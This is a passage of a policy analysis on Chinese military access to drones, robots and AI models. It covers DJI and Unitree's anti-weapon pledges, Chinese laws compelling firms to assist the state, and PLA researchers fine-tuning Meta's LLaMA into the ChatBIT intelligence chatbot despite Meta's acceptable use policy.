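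The suspension probably made drones more expensive and slower to get without cutting off either army. DJI's refusal to adapt its products may have mattered more, because soldiers and volunteers had to work out how to attach grenades to camera drones. An army using an open-weight model can hire an integrator to adapt it.

### The American courts on DJI's policy

DJI cited its opposition to combat use, and the suspension, when it sued to get off the Section 1260H list. Judge Paul Friedman of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against it on 26 September 2025 in *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. U.S. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had to show that DJI contributed to China's defence industry, and Friedman held that a company does so if its product has "substantial military application". He pointed to the drones carrying explosives and called DJI's policy against military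 use "irrelevant", because it did not change what armies could do, or were already doing, with the drones.

Friedman rejected the Pentagon's claim that the Communist Party indirectly owned DJI. The Pentagon had evidence that Chengtong, a state investment company, bought DJI shares in 2018 and still held some in 2024, but it could not show how many. Friedman read the law as requiring some degree of control, and there was no sign that Chengtong had any say in DJI's decisions.

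He also found too little evidence for two other grounds. The Pentagon had claimed that DJI was affiliated with the industry ministry, based largely on its help in drafting a safety standard for civilian drones. It had also claimed that DJI was in a military-civil fusion zone in Xi'an, but it had confused two zones in that city and cited a DJI headquarters that is actually in Shenzhen, more than 1,000 miles away. DJI stayed on the list because a planning agency with military links had recognised it, along with 1,635 others, as a "National Enterprise Technology Center", a status that brings subsidies and tax breaks.

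On 14 August 2026 an appeals court upheld most of this but reversed the finding that DJI contributed to the defence industry. The Pentagon had blacked out everything in that part of its report except the heading, according to the D.C. Circuit's *SZ DJI Technology Co. v. United States Department of Defense* (2026). Friedman had not read the classified version and had relied instead on the government's arguments in court and on other parts of the report. A court may judge an agency only by the agency's own reasons, so the case went back to him. His dismissal of DJI's policy was part of the overturned reasoning, but the appeal judges did not consider whether such a policy should count.

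The Pentagon had meanwhile listed DJI again in June 2026, on partly new grounds. It described DJI as directly affiliated with the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force under the same command as the PLA, but published no evidence for this. DJI could sell camera drones to the police for watching crowds without breaching a policy on combat, though a closer relationship would make its declarations much harder to believe.

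The same list, in the Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), includes Alibaba and Baidu. Four months earlier, the Pentagon had posted and withdrawn an edition that named both. It cited affiliations with the industry ministry and with the commission that manages state-owned companies, but did not allege in the notice that either company had supplied the PLA. The threat of being listed on such grounds gives a model developer little reason to turn military customers away.

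### Unitree and the 2022 open letter

In July 2022, before Unitree had made any pledge, a video spread online of a robot dog just like its Go1 firing a machine gun. In August a similar machine appeared at a Russian arms fair with a rocket launcher on its back. In the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker distances itself from Russian military convention* (2022), Unitree's co-founder Chen Li said that the company sold nothing to Russia's military and could not track where the robot came from. "It must be someone reselling the product to them," he said. The Go1 cost $2,700, so many people could have bought one.

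That October, Unitree signed an open letter with five other robot makers: Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics. They pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to support others in doing so, Fortune (2022) reported. They also promised to review customers' intended uses "when possible", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks.

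The pledge was about weapons and did not rule out selling to armies. Boston Dynamics had developed an early robot, BigDog, as a possible pack animal for the US Army. Its chief executive, Robert Playter, said in an email to Axios, quoted by The Robot Report, that he was worried about "makeshift efforts by individuals" to arm robots. An army can buy an unarmed robot dog and bolt on its own rifle, and the maker, having given no help, can still claim to have kept the pledge.

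### Unitree's robots with the PLA

In May 2024 the PLA displayed robot dogs during Golden Dragon, an exercise with Cambodia. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* describes two machines, weighing about 15 and 50 kilograms. Unitree's name was clearly visible on the side of an armed robot dog, according to *Meet the Chinese army's latest weapon*, a Guardian report republished by AOL. Unitree denied selling to the Chinese military, and it was unclear how the army had got the robot.

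In April 2025 the PLA released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a Unitree Go2 with a rifle on its back runs beside soldiers and hits a target. In July a vocational college in Chongqing published pictures of two armed Unitree robot dogs, one of which fired a rocket across an athletics field. In August Unitree said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications, according to ThreatBeat.

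Kharon found a possible route from Unitree to the PLA in university purchasing records from 2018 to May 2025. At least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licences for classified defence research, and at least five were on American or Canadian export-control lists. In documents from December 2022, two months after the open letter, North University of China, a centre of weapons research, gave "weapon science and technology" as the purpose of its Unitree purchase. The seller could have learned this by asking. However, Kharon did not trace any of the universities' robots to a PLA unit, and a university can study a robot dog without passing it on.

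The PLA's notices do not show how it got Unitree's robots. Reuters' *From dance floor to war* (2026) reviewed more than 100 Chinese military documents and found a May 2025 tender for a humanoid robot. Unitree makes humanoid robots, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had won the tender or which model the winner supplied.

Like the PLA, the US Marines have armed one of these machines. They tested a Unitree robot with a rocket launcher in November 2023, and nobody suggests that Unitree approved.

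In June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to the Section 1260H list, citing indirect state ownership and the company's designation as a "Little Giant", a government award for promising smaller firms. As with Alibaba, it did not mention military sales. In August, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *China’s newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* that an armed version of Unitree's wheeled AS2-W had appeared in joint military drills a few weeks before the company unveiled the robot. This identification is somewhat uncertain because the PLA also uses a four-legged machine called Robot Wolf. According to Aktuálně.cz's *Robopsi s puškami vpadnou do domu jako první*, that machine comes from China South Industries Group, a state arms maker.

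None of the reporting shows Unitree itself fitting a weapon to a robot, so it may have kept the 2022 pledge as written. But the pledge did not keep its robots out of PLA exercises, and even if Unitree found a way to stop the army from using its robots, the army could still use Robot Wolf.

### Tracing a robot and tracing a model

When a drone or robot is found in a war, the manufacturer can use its serial number to identify the dealer who received it. The dealer may have a record of the first buyer, but later owners are often untraceable because private buyers can resell without telling anyone. Even identifying the dealer requires the machine or a good photograph of it. The robot at the Moscow fair had a black cover, which may be one reason Chen could only guess how it got there.

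Unitree sells few enough robots that it could check its larger orders. It sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots and 5,500 humanoids in 2025, or about 64 machines a day, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026). In March 2025, Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, bought $1.15 million worth of Unitree products. A local news outlet called it the largest order any university had placed, so Unitree presumably noticed it.

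Every downloaded copy of a model is identical, and a contractor can get one from another contractor without visiting the developer's page. If investigators found Qwen on a captured military computer, Alibaba could not tell from the file who had first downloaded it. Alibaba could give each customer a slightly different, marked copy, but only if it ended public downloads.

DJI also has leverage over its dealers that no open-weight developer has over integrators. A dealer that sells to an army risks losing its next shipment, and with it the income from all its civilian customers. An integrator that installs DeepSeek on a military network runs no comparable risk, because the next DeepSeek model will be as free to download as the last. DJI can also withhold repairs. Even with these advantages, it could not keep its drones out of the war in Ukraine.

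A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more control over how it is used than DJI has over its drones, which DJI cannot monitor when they fly offline. Such a developer cannot use DJI's excuse that its products leave its control.

### The Chinese state's response

There are no reports of the Chinese state punishing either company for its declaration. Kharon investigated Unitree's ties to the state and found a good deal of support. Emergency government funding saved the company from possible collapse in 2017, and the city of Hangzhou subsidises it heavily. In February 2025, more than two years after the open letter, Xi Jinping invited its founder, Wang Xingxing, and five other entrepreneurs to speak at a closed meeting. The investment arm of the state-owned China Mobile backed Unitree's funding round that June. Unitree was worth about $9 billion when it listed its shares in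 Shanghai in August 2026.

Beijing seems to have been comfortable with DJI's position too. The Global Times article of August 2023 reported both the company's opposition to military use and its promise to follow the government's new controls on drone exports. Since the state was restricting drone exports itself, DJI was hardly defying it by discouraging foreign armies from buying.

This tolerance is poor evidence of how the state would treat a company that refused the PLA. DJI withdrew from a foreign war in which China claimed to be neutral, and the PLA filmed Unitree's robots with the logo showing despite the company's pledge. Neither company is known to have refused a request from the PLA.

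Chinese companies may have turned down military orders without saying so. In March 2025 Beijing introduced rules restricting what people can publish about the military. Austin Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told Kharon that even if Unitree knew more about the PLA's use of its robots, it could not disclose the details without breaking the law. A company that had refused a military order would have the same reason to keep it secret.

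## What Chinese law and state control mean for a firm that refuses

Suppose a PLA unit asked Moonshot for the version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that it had trained with the hacking material left in the training data, and Moonshot refused. The unit could not download that version, so this refusal, unlike most, would matter. The consequences would depend on which part of the state had asked and whether China was at peace.

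Four national laws oblige Chinese companies to help with security or defence. The laws overlap and are loosely worded, but they do not authorise every officer to demand whatever the army wants.

| Law | Who may ask | For what | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (2017) | Civilian and military intelligence bodies | Help with intelligence work | At any time | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
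| National Security Law (2015) | State security, police and "relevant military organs" | "Necessary support and assistance" | At any time | Liability, with no penalty fixed in the general articles |
| National Defence Law (revised 2020) | The armed forces; governments, for requisition | Assistance; property | Assistance at any time, requisition for mobilisation | Liability, with no penalty fixed in the general articles |
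| National Defence Mobilisation Law (revised 2026) | Mainly governments, on the army's behalf | Property, services, priority supply | Mostly after a mobilisation decision | Enforced compliance and fines, in the April 2026 draft |

### What an intelligence agency can demand

American officials cite the National Intelligence Law most often. Article 7, as roughly translated in *2017 PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017), requires any organisation or citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work and to keep its secrets. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation", according to the summary by China Justice Observer, a legal information site.

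The Government of Canada's *China’s intelligence law and the country’s future intelligence competitions* notes that the law does not name the intelligence agencies it covers. Article 5 includes the intelligence bodies of the military, the police and the state security ministry. The Cyberspace Force bureau whose staff reportedly visited Zhipu could therefore probably use Article 14 to demand help, but a military hospital or supply office could not. The help must also serve intelligence work, which easily covers providing customer records or the unfiltered Kimi for use against a foreign network, but hardly covers software for scheduling convoys.

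Under Article 28, the authorities can detain people for up to 15 days for obstructing intelligence work, and can prosecute them if the obstruction amounts to a crime. It is unclear whether a polite refusal would count as obstruction, but if it did, a manager would be the one detained.

Lawyers disagree about how much Article 7 requires of firms. Tanner (2017) argued in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* that the law created "ill-defined and open-ended" obligations and shifted Beijing's security legislation from defence to offence. On this reading, an agency could order Moonshot to help it break into a foreign company. The Chinese law professor Gu Bin answered that intelligence work under the law "must be defensive in nature", which would oblige a firm to help catch foreign spies but not to spy itself. Gu has some support in the text. According to China Justice Observer's summary, the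 agencies collect intelligence on harmful acts by foreign bodies, or people working with them, to prevent or punish those acts.

The Diplomat (2019) objected that Gu had conceded the duty and was disputing only when the spying could begin. The objection is fair, and "defensive" is a broad term, since an agency can describe almost any foreign military network as a threat.

Some Western scholars of Chinese law also think that foreigners overstate Article 7. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School has pointed out that it requires help only "in accordance with law" and sets no penalty of its own. But he thinks the text matters little, because the state has other ways to get what it wants. A legal opinion commissioned by Huawei found that no Chinese law could force the company to build back doors into its equipment. Donald Clarke of George Washington University similarly replied in 2019 that the useful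 question was whether Huawei could refuse a government that the law does not effectively restrain.

Moonshot could argue from Gu's reading, but no independent judge would hear the argument. Article 27 lets organisations report abuses by intelligence agencies, but other officials handle the complaints. Because Article 7 imposes secrecy, the public would not normally learn of a demand or a refusal, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that agencies make no demands or that no firm has refused one.

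### What the army can demand in peacetime

The National Security Law requires citizens and organisations to give "necessary support and assistance" to "relevant military organs", as well as to the police and state security, according to China Justice Observer's summary. The law's definition of national security includes the "welfare of the people" and "other major interests of the state", in the official English of China Daily's *National Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2015). A PLA unit could justify nearly any request under this definition.

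A reluctant company would rely on the word "necessary". A unit that wanted a model for translation could hardly show that it needed Moonshot's help when it could download DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM for free. It would have a better case for needing the unfiltered Kimi, though DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash comes close. Article 13 makes those who fail in their duty liable "in accordance with the law" but sets no penalty, so an official who wanted to punish Moonshot would have to find one elsewhere.

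Articles 7 and 11 of the National Defence Law also don't specify what a software company's obligations are. Article 7 requires enterprises to "support and participate in accordance with the law in national defense development", and Article 11 holds those who refuse their defence obligations "legally responsible". China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) gives both articles in official English.

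The later chapters, also published by China Daily, are more concrete. Article 56 requires organisations to provide "convenience or other assistance" for military training, readiness and operations, in peace as well as war. Article 54 requires companies that take military orders to deliver goods and services of adequate quality. That duty begins when a company accepts an order, and no article in the chapters on general principles and on organisations' duties plainly obliges a developer to bid for one.

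In peacetime, a procurement office would have a weak legal basis for insisting that Moonshot accept an ordinary contract. It could cite several solemnly worded duties, but no clause that requires a private software company to take the work.

### What changes after mobilisation

War, or the threat of it, would give the state more power over firms. The legislature adopted a revised National Defence Mobilisation Law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Officials define mobilisation as the measures that move the country quickly from peace to war and "convert economic and social strength into national defense capabilities", according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). A new clause commits the state to using advanced technologies and developing mobilisation capabilities in "emerging fields". Berliner Zeitung's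 *China* cites experts who expect those fields to include AI.

The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, decides on mobilisation, and the president then issues the order. Under the draft revision that the legislature published in April 2026, the cabinet and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, may instead take the measures they need at once when China faces a direct threat, and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

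The grounds for mobilisation now include threats to China's "development interests", which alarmed several analysts. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) calls the wider grounds the key change. The Institute for the Study of War, quoted in Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis*, thinks they may let Beijing use the law without a war. That is possible, but the National Defence Law has listed development interests as a ground for mobilisation since January 2021. Thorne's *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024) already described a system for "war and non-war emergencies" that could requisition private property.

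According to the April draft, after a mobilisation decision, governments from the county level up may requisition civilian resources if the reserves run short. A PLA unit states what it needs, and the government takes the property and issues a receipt. The draft defines these resources as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials. Moonshot's data centre fits that definition well, but its model weights fit it poorly. The government must return what it takes and restore anything it has altered, which makes little sense for a file it can copy. The final law also gives the state a power of "expropriation", which lets it take property permanently, so Moonshot could not count on this gap to protect its weights.

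Two other articles of the draft do mention software. Companies with military research, production or maintenance tasks would have to stockpile the data and software they need. Once mobilisation begins, anyone who supplies such a company with technology, data or software would have to put that company's needs first. If an integrator had such a task and depended on Kimi, officials could treat Moonshot as its supplier and require it to serve the integrator before other customers. Moonshot might object that publishing a file for anyone to use does not make it a supplier to any particular company.

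The draft would penalise companies that refuse or deliberately delay "military procurement". The government would first order them to comply by a deadline, then force them to, and could add a fine of an unspecified amount. The 2010 law had a similar clause. Other offences in the draft, such as a reservist's failure to report, expressly apply only after the state has decided to mobilise. The procurement clause has no such limit, so an official could claim that it applies without a mobilisation decision.

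That reading is probably wrong. The law governs mobilisation and preparation for it, and the draft has no article requiring a company without a defence task to accept army orders in peacetime. But a company that received a letter quoting the clause would have to decide whether to rely on its lawyers' opinion and challenge the government's.

Hoffman's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* argues that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime planning and that the legal system treats a model like Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset". This is right about wartime but less convincing about the present, because the draft law's duties on data and software fall on companies with military tasks and, after mobilisation, on their suppliers. The draft does require some sectors, including telecommunications and network security, to prepare support teams in peacetime. AI developers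 are not among the listed sectors, though Alibaba and Tencent might be covered through their other businesses.

Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) concludes from the new system for mobilisation data that no company's data is legally out of the army's reach. Datenna sells checks on Chinese business partners, so it has an interest in worrying its readers. But it also reports that special mobilisation measures must meet tests of "necessity, reasonableness, and timeliness", a limit that the alarmed accounts tend to omit. A company would still have to rely on the officials who imposed the measures to apply those tests.

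The state may have less power over firms in practice than in law. Domino Theory cites a Beijing defence think tank that complained that civilian firms are hard to mobilise, and warned that resources nobody can quickly identify and legally allocate are not "actual defense capabilities". The law is partly meant to fix this. The US government has similar powers and threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic.

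### Control without a statute

An official who wanted the unfiltered Kimi would probably not start by citing these laws. Chinese company law requires firms to provide the conditions for Communist Party organisations to operate, and large technology companies have Party committees. In a private firm the committee usually has no formal vote on contracts, but its secretary may be a senior manager, and its members can tell the Party what the company is planning.

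The state also holds small stakes with special rights. In 2021 a state investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and a seat on its board, and in 2023 another took 1 per cent of an Alibaba subsidiary. These companies carry news and video, and the state seems mainly concerned with what people publish there. But the stakes also let an official sit in on discussions of the company's business.

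DeepSeek's ownership is simpler. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled the company through a majority stake in its parent when a House committee investigated it in 2025, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities around Chinese AI*. The committee found that Liang's trading firm, High-Flyer, had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek. A founder who does not need other people's money is freer to turn down a customer, but Liang's control also means that the state has only one person to persuade.

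Leaders have given Liang a good deal of attention. On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, he attended a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later he was in the audience when Xi Jinping met private entrepreneurs, as was Jack Ma, who was back in favour after years out of public view. Nothing in the official accounts suggests that anyone discussed military work. But such invitations are valuable to a company, and managers know that the state can stop sending them.

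Travel restrictions are a more direct form of pressure. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding staff passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. These measures were probably meant to protect trade secrets and keep staff out of reach of American investigators. Whatever their purpose, they would make it harder for a researcher who objected to military work to leave for a job abroad.

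The Chinese government can act against an AI company even after it has moved abroad, as it did with Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, and its Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced a review of whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on investment and technology exports. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it.

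In the Manus case, the state stopped a sale but did not force anyone to supply the army. But a developer that wanted to escape military customers by moving abroad or selling itself to a foreign owner would have to expect the same treatment. The case also suggests that officials can improvise, since they began with export and investment rules and ended with a prohibition from a different agency.

CNAS describes a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers", and the Manus case fits that description. But this is how Beijing acts when it has decided that something matters, and it never decides that about much of what companies do.

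### Companies that resisted

In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent had refused to give their customers' loan data to Baihang, a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. Affiliates of both companies owned shares in Baihang, but the data was worth more to them if they kept it. For a time, the two companies faced few consequences for refusing.

The refusal did not last. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of Ant, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and ordered it to restructure. In September 2021 Ant's consumer-credit service said it was beginning to share data with the central bank's credit database. The case shows that a large company could hold out against a financial regulator for about two years, and that its position then depended on whether the leadership took an interest. It does not show that regulators punished Ant for withholding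 the loan data, which was one issue among many in that campaign.

The ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York in June 2021, although regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Within days, China's internet regulator ordered Didi's app out of Chinese app stores. A year later, the regulator fined the company about 8 billion yuan for mishandling data.

DeepSeek may have resisted more gently. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged it to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After repeated technical failures, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only to run the model. A company with a good technical reason can decline official advice without appearing defiant, and a developer that did not want to work for the PLA would probably take a similar approach. It could say it lacks staff, quote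 a high price, or recommend an integrator that knows the army's systems.

These disputes all concerned money, data or chips, and involved civilian officials. There is no public case of a Chinese AI company defying the army, and a firm that refused the PLA would lack the public sympathy it might get for protecting customers' loan records. Still, the cases are evidence against the claim that every Chinese company obeys every request. They also suggest that refusal works best when it is quiet and when nobody senior cares much about the outcome.

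### Why the army seldom needs to force anyone

An integrator can install published Qwen models for a PLA unit without asking Alibaba. Legal compulsion would therefore be useful only for obtaining what Alibaba has not published: closed models such as Qwen 3 Max, unreleased versions, customers' data, and engineers' time.

The state could seize a file or a server in a day, but it would have a much harder time making unwilling engineers adapt a model well, because the officers supervising them could not easily tell a real difficulty from an invented one. The army also has hundreds of willing contractors it could use instead.

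The state has its own reasons to favour open release, most of them unrelated to the army. Beijing wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and in August 2025 the cabinet made wide adoption the central aim of its AI policy through the AI+ Initiative. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, the state is subsidising users' access to models, and some provinces have offered to cut cloud companies' electricity bills by up to half. Free models allow the same subsidies to support more use. They also reduce China's dependence on American suppliers.

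Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar who testified to the House Select Committee on China, thinks companies and policymakers agree on releasing open weights. Open weights win users abroad, while American companies earn far more direct revenue from their closed models. The Commission leaves open whether China prefers this approach or adopted it because it has fewer chips. Both could be true. If openness is a policy, Beijing will defend it when companies want to close their models to earn more. If companies chose it because they had fewer chips, they may abandon it once they can sell access at American prices.

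If the leading developers closed their best models, the army would have to get the weights from them by contract or compulsion, and a refusal would start to hinder the army. The laws on support and assistance, which are nearly irrelevant to an open model, would become important. The developers would also see more of what their customers did, so the agencies would have more reason to ask them for data.

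For now, open release lets the PLA use a popular company's models without the state ordering the company to supply them. Such an order would cause damage abroad if it leaked. Open release also lets foreign armies use the models. Beijing appears to accept this for most models, but its draft export rules would let it reconsider for the largest ones.

### Whether Beijing could restrain the PLA

The Chinese state can overrule a developer, and it can also restrict military use of models in ways the developer cannot. Under Article 15 of the National Defence Law, the Central Military Commission decides which weapons and equipment the PLA has and issues the military's regulations. Article 16 puts its chairman, Xi, in charge. If the commission banned language models from a task, the ban would apply to every model, whatever its licence, including renamed copies and models on isolated networks. The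 PLA can enforce rules across all its branches when it wants to, as it did with the purchasing ban on 100 Trust.

Beijing's public statements on military AI sound restrained. At the United Nations in 2018 China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. A weapon would have to act without any human control, be impossible to stop once launched, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn and expand its own abilities. In a December 2021 position paper China called for weapon systems to stay under human control and urged the major powers to be prudent with military AI. It repeated these themes in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 and in an arms control white paper in November 2025.

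The most specific commitment came on 16 November 2024, when Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly said so, and both governments published the statement. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. A commander who ordered a launch after reading a language model's summary of radar warnings would still have made the decision. The statement is also not a treaty and has no means of verification. None of the PLA procurement notices that name DeepSeek or Qwen involves anything close to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

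China has been less willing to sign declarations at the international summits on military AI. It endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more detailed "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024, which about 60 countries supported. The blueprint included human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi accepted two months later in Lima, so China probably objected to something else, perhaps the other commitments or the fact that American allies had organised the forum. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not.

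The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which China joined in 1983, binds the PLA. It forbids indiscriminate attacks and requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. Those rules would cover an AI system that picked targets, but mostly not one that drafted reports or planned fuel supplies. China does not have to publish the results of its checks.

Domestic AI rules do little more to limit military use. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model on a military network. The Data Security Law leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, so the civilian regulators who can summon Zhipu or Alibaba have no authority over what a PLA unit does with GLM or Qwen. The commission has published no binding limit on how the PLA may use commercial AI, though it may well have internal rules on which models units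 can install and who must check their output. PLA researchers who worry about unreliable models would have good reason to want such rules.

If it did, the limit would probably reflect the commission's own concerns, such as secrecy, reliability and the Party's control over the use of force. Those concerns could keep DeepSeek out of a missile unit's command system more effectively than any licence. They would not protect a developer that objected to helping the army fight at all, and a foreign government could not check whether the PLA was obeying the rule.

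## Meta's Llama and other American models in Chinese military research

American AI companies can refuse the PLA without fearing the Chinese state, and several forbid it to use their models. Chinese military researchers have used those models anyway. Meta published the weights of its Llama models but banned their military use. OpenAI and Anthropic kept GPT-3.5 and Claude on their own servers and did not offer them in China. The researchers gained something from all three companies' models, but far more from Meta's.

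### ChatBIT

In 2024 a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology published *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues), which describes a chatbot called ChatBIT. The model is designed to answer questions in open-source intelligence, the analysis of published material such as news reports. Two of the six researchers worked at institutes of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, and the others were at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University.

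The researchers thought that language models made up too many facts for intelligence work, and they tried to fix this with specialist data. They collected about 100,000 records of military dialogue online and used them to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA-13B, which means they continued the finished model's training on this small, specialised set of examples. The model has 13 billion parameters. At two bytes each, these take up about 26 gigabytes, so the model fits on one data-centre chip.

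The researchers compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American university researchers had also built on LLaMA, and ChatBIT scored 1.6 to 3.2 points higher on all four measures. These measures, BLEU and three kinds of ROUGE, count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer. An answer with the right vocabulary and the wrong date can still score well, so the results are weak evidence of whether the researchers had stopped the model from inventing facts. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives a more telling example from the paper, in which ChatBIT described the US Army Research Laboratory accurately and Vicuna got it wrong.

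ChatBIT became known through a Reuters report of 1 November 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), which said it had outperformed models roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. ChatBIT beat one small model from 2023 by a few points. The 90 per cent figure seems to come from Vicuna's makers, who compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, used GPT-4 only as the judge, and called the exercise unscientific.

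Reuters also identified the base model as Llama 2 but dated it to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. The researchers almost certainly used the first version, because they write "LLaMA-13B" and the training corpus of one trillion tokens that Cheung mentions matches it. The version matters because Meta gave the first LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied for them, though somebody posted them online about a week later.

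The researchers did not disclose whether ChatBIT had entered service. They hoped to extend it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions. Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But Meta had already trained the underlying model on a trillion tokens, so the Chinese team needed only the last, inexpensive step of training.

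Other defence researchers used Llama 2. Cheung describes a paper by staff of AVIC, the state aircraft maker, who had the model choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second program handled the moment-to-moment manoeuvres. Their score in simulated air combat rose by 25 to 31 per cent. An institute of the arms maker Norinco studied Llama 2 for directing simulated troops in training exercises. Like ChatBIT, both were research projects, and a better score in the researchers' own simulator does not show that the system could jam real radar.

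### Meta's ban and its limits

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids using the model for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". Meta had much the same rule when Reuters asked about ChatBIT. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, replied that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy".

Pomfret and Pang point out that Meta has few ways to enforce its ban on military use because its models are public. It cannot recall a copy, and it seems to have learned of ChatBIT from a journalist who had read the paper. The licences for Llama 2 and later versions send disputes to Californian courts, and a Chinese court would be very unlikely to enforce an American judgment against the Academy of Military Science. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". DeepSeek, by contrast, could have sued violators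 in Chinese courts when it still banned military use.

Meta also called the alleged role of a single "outdated" Llama model irrelevant, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), because China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models at least as fast as American ones. Events since then have largely supported this argument. Of the ten PLA procurement notices that name a Chinese model and a purpose, none that specifies its models lists Llama by name. The argument is less convincing for 2023, when Llama was the obvious base for a small team and the Chinese alternatives were weaker. It also depends on Llama and the Chinese models being separate, which they often are not. For example, the smaller DeepSeek model that a PLA laboratory requested in 2025 was probably built on Llama.

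### The exception for American and allied armies

Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to the American military. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that US defence and national security agencies could use the models, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents for technicians. Scale AI, a data company, was tuning it to plan operations and find adversaries' vulnerabilities, uses that are hard to tell apart from those the ChatBIT team hoped for.

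Meta widened the exception to include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand in late 2024. In September 2025 it added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and EU institutions, according to Kaplan (2025), *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*. Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would consult the US government about adding more. He recommended Llama to these governments because they could run it without passing sensitive data through a third party and could train it on their own secret material. The PLA prefers open weights for the same reasons.

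Gizmodo described the 2024 announcement as a shift away from Meta's own policy, but the text of the ban still appears in the policy for Llama 4, which Meta released in April 2025. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* invites government agencies and their partners to email a detailed request for permission if the policy prohibits what they want to do. Meta therefore no longer objects to all military use, only to use by armies it has not approved.

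Meta may reasonably allow American military use of Llama while banning Chinese military use, and it never claimed to be neutral between the two countries. But until it made the American exception in November 2024, the ban probably did more to keep Llama out of American defence projects than out of Chinese ones. Lockheed Martin would want Meta's permission, for legal reasons, before building a product on Llama, while the Academy of Military Science used the model without asking.

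### Meta's position in 2026

In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model and seemed to have given up open release. LeMagIT's *Muse Spark* attributes this break with the Llama years to competition with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In August Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said more would follow.

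Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Building a military chatbot like ChatBIT on Glimmer would not breach that licence, though American export law still applies to dealings with the PLA. DeepSeek likewise released R1 under a permissive licence in January 2025.

In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, a larger model for programming and agents, and kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, said the company generally does not publish its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. He also expected developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and considered foreign adoption good. Meta seems to want to prevent anyone from running its best model on their own machines, but does not seem to be trying to keep its open models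 out of China.

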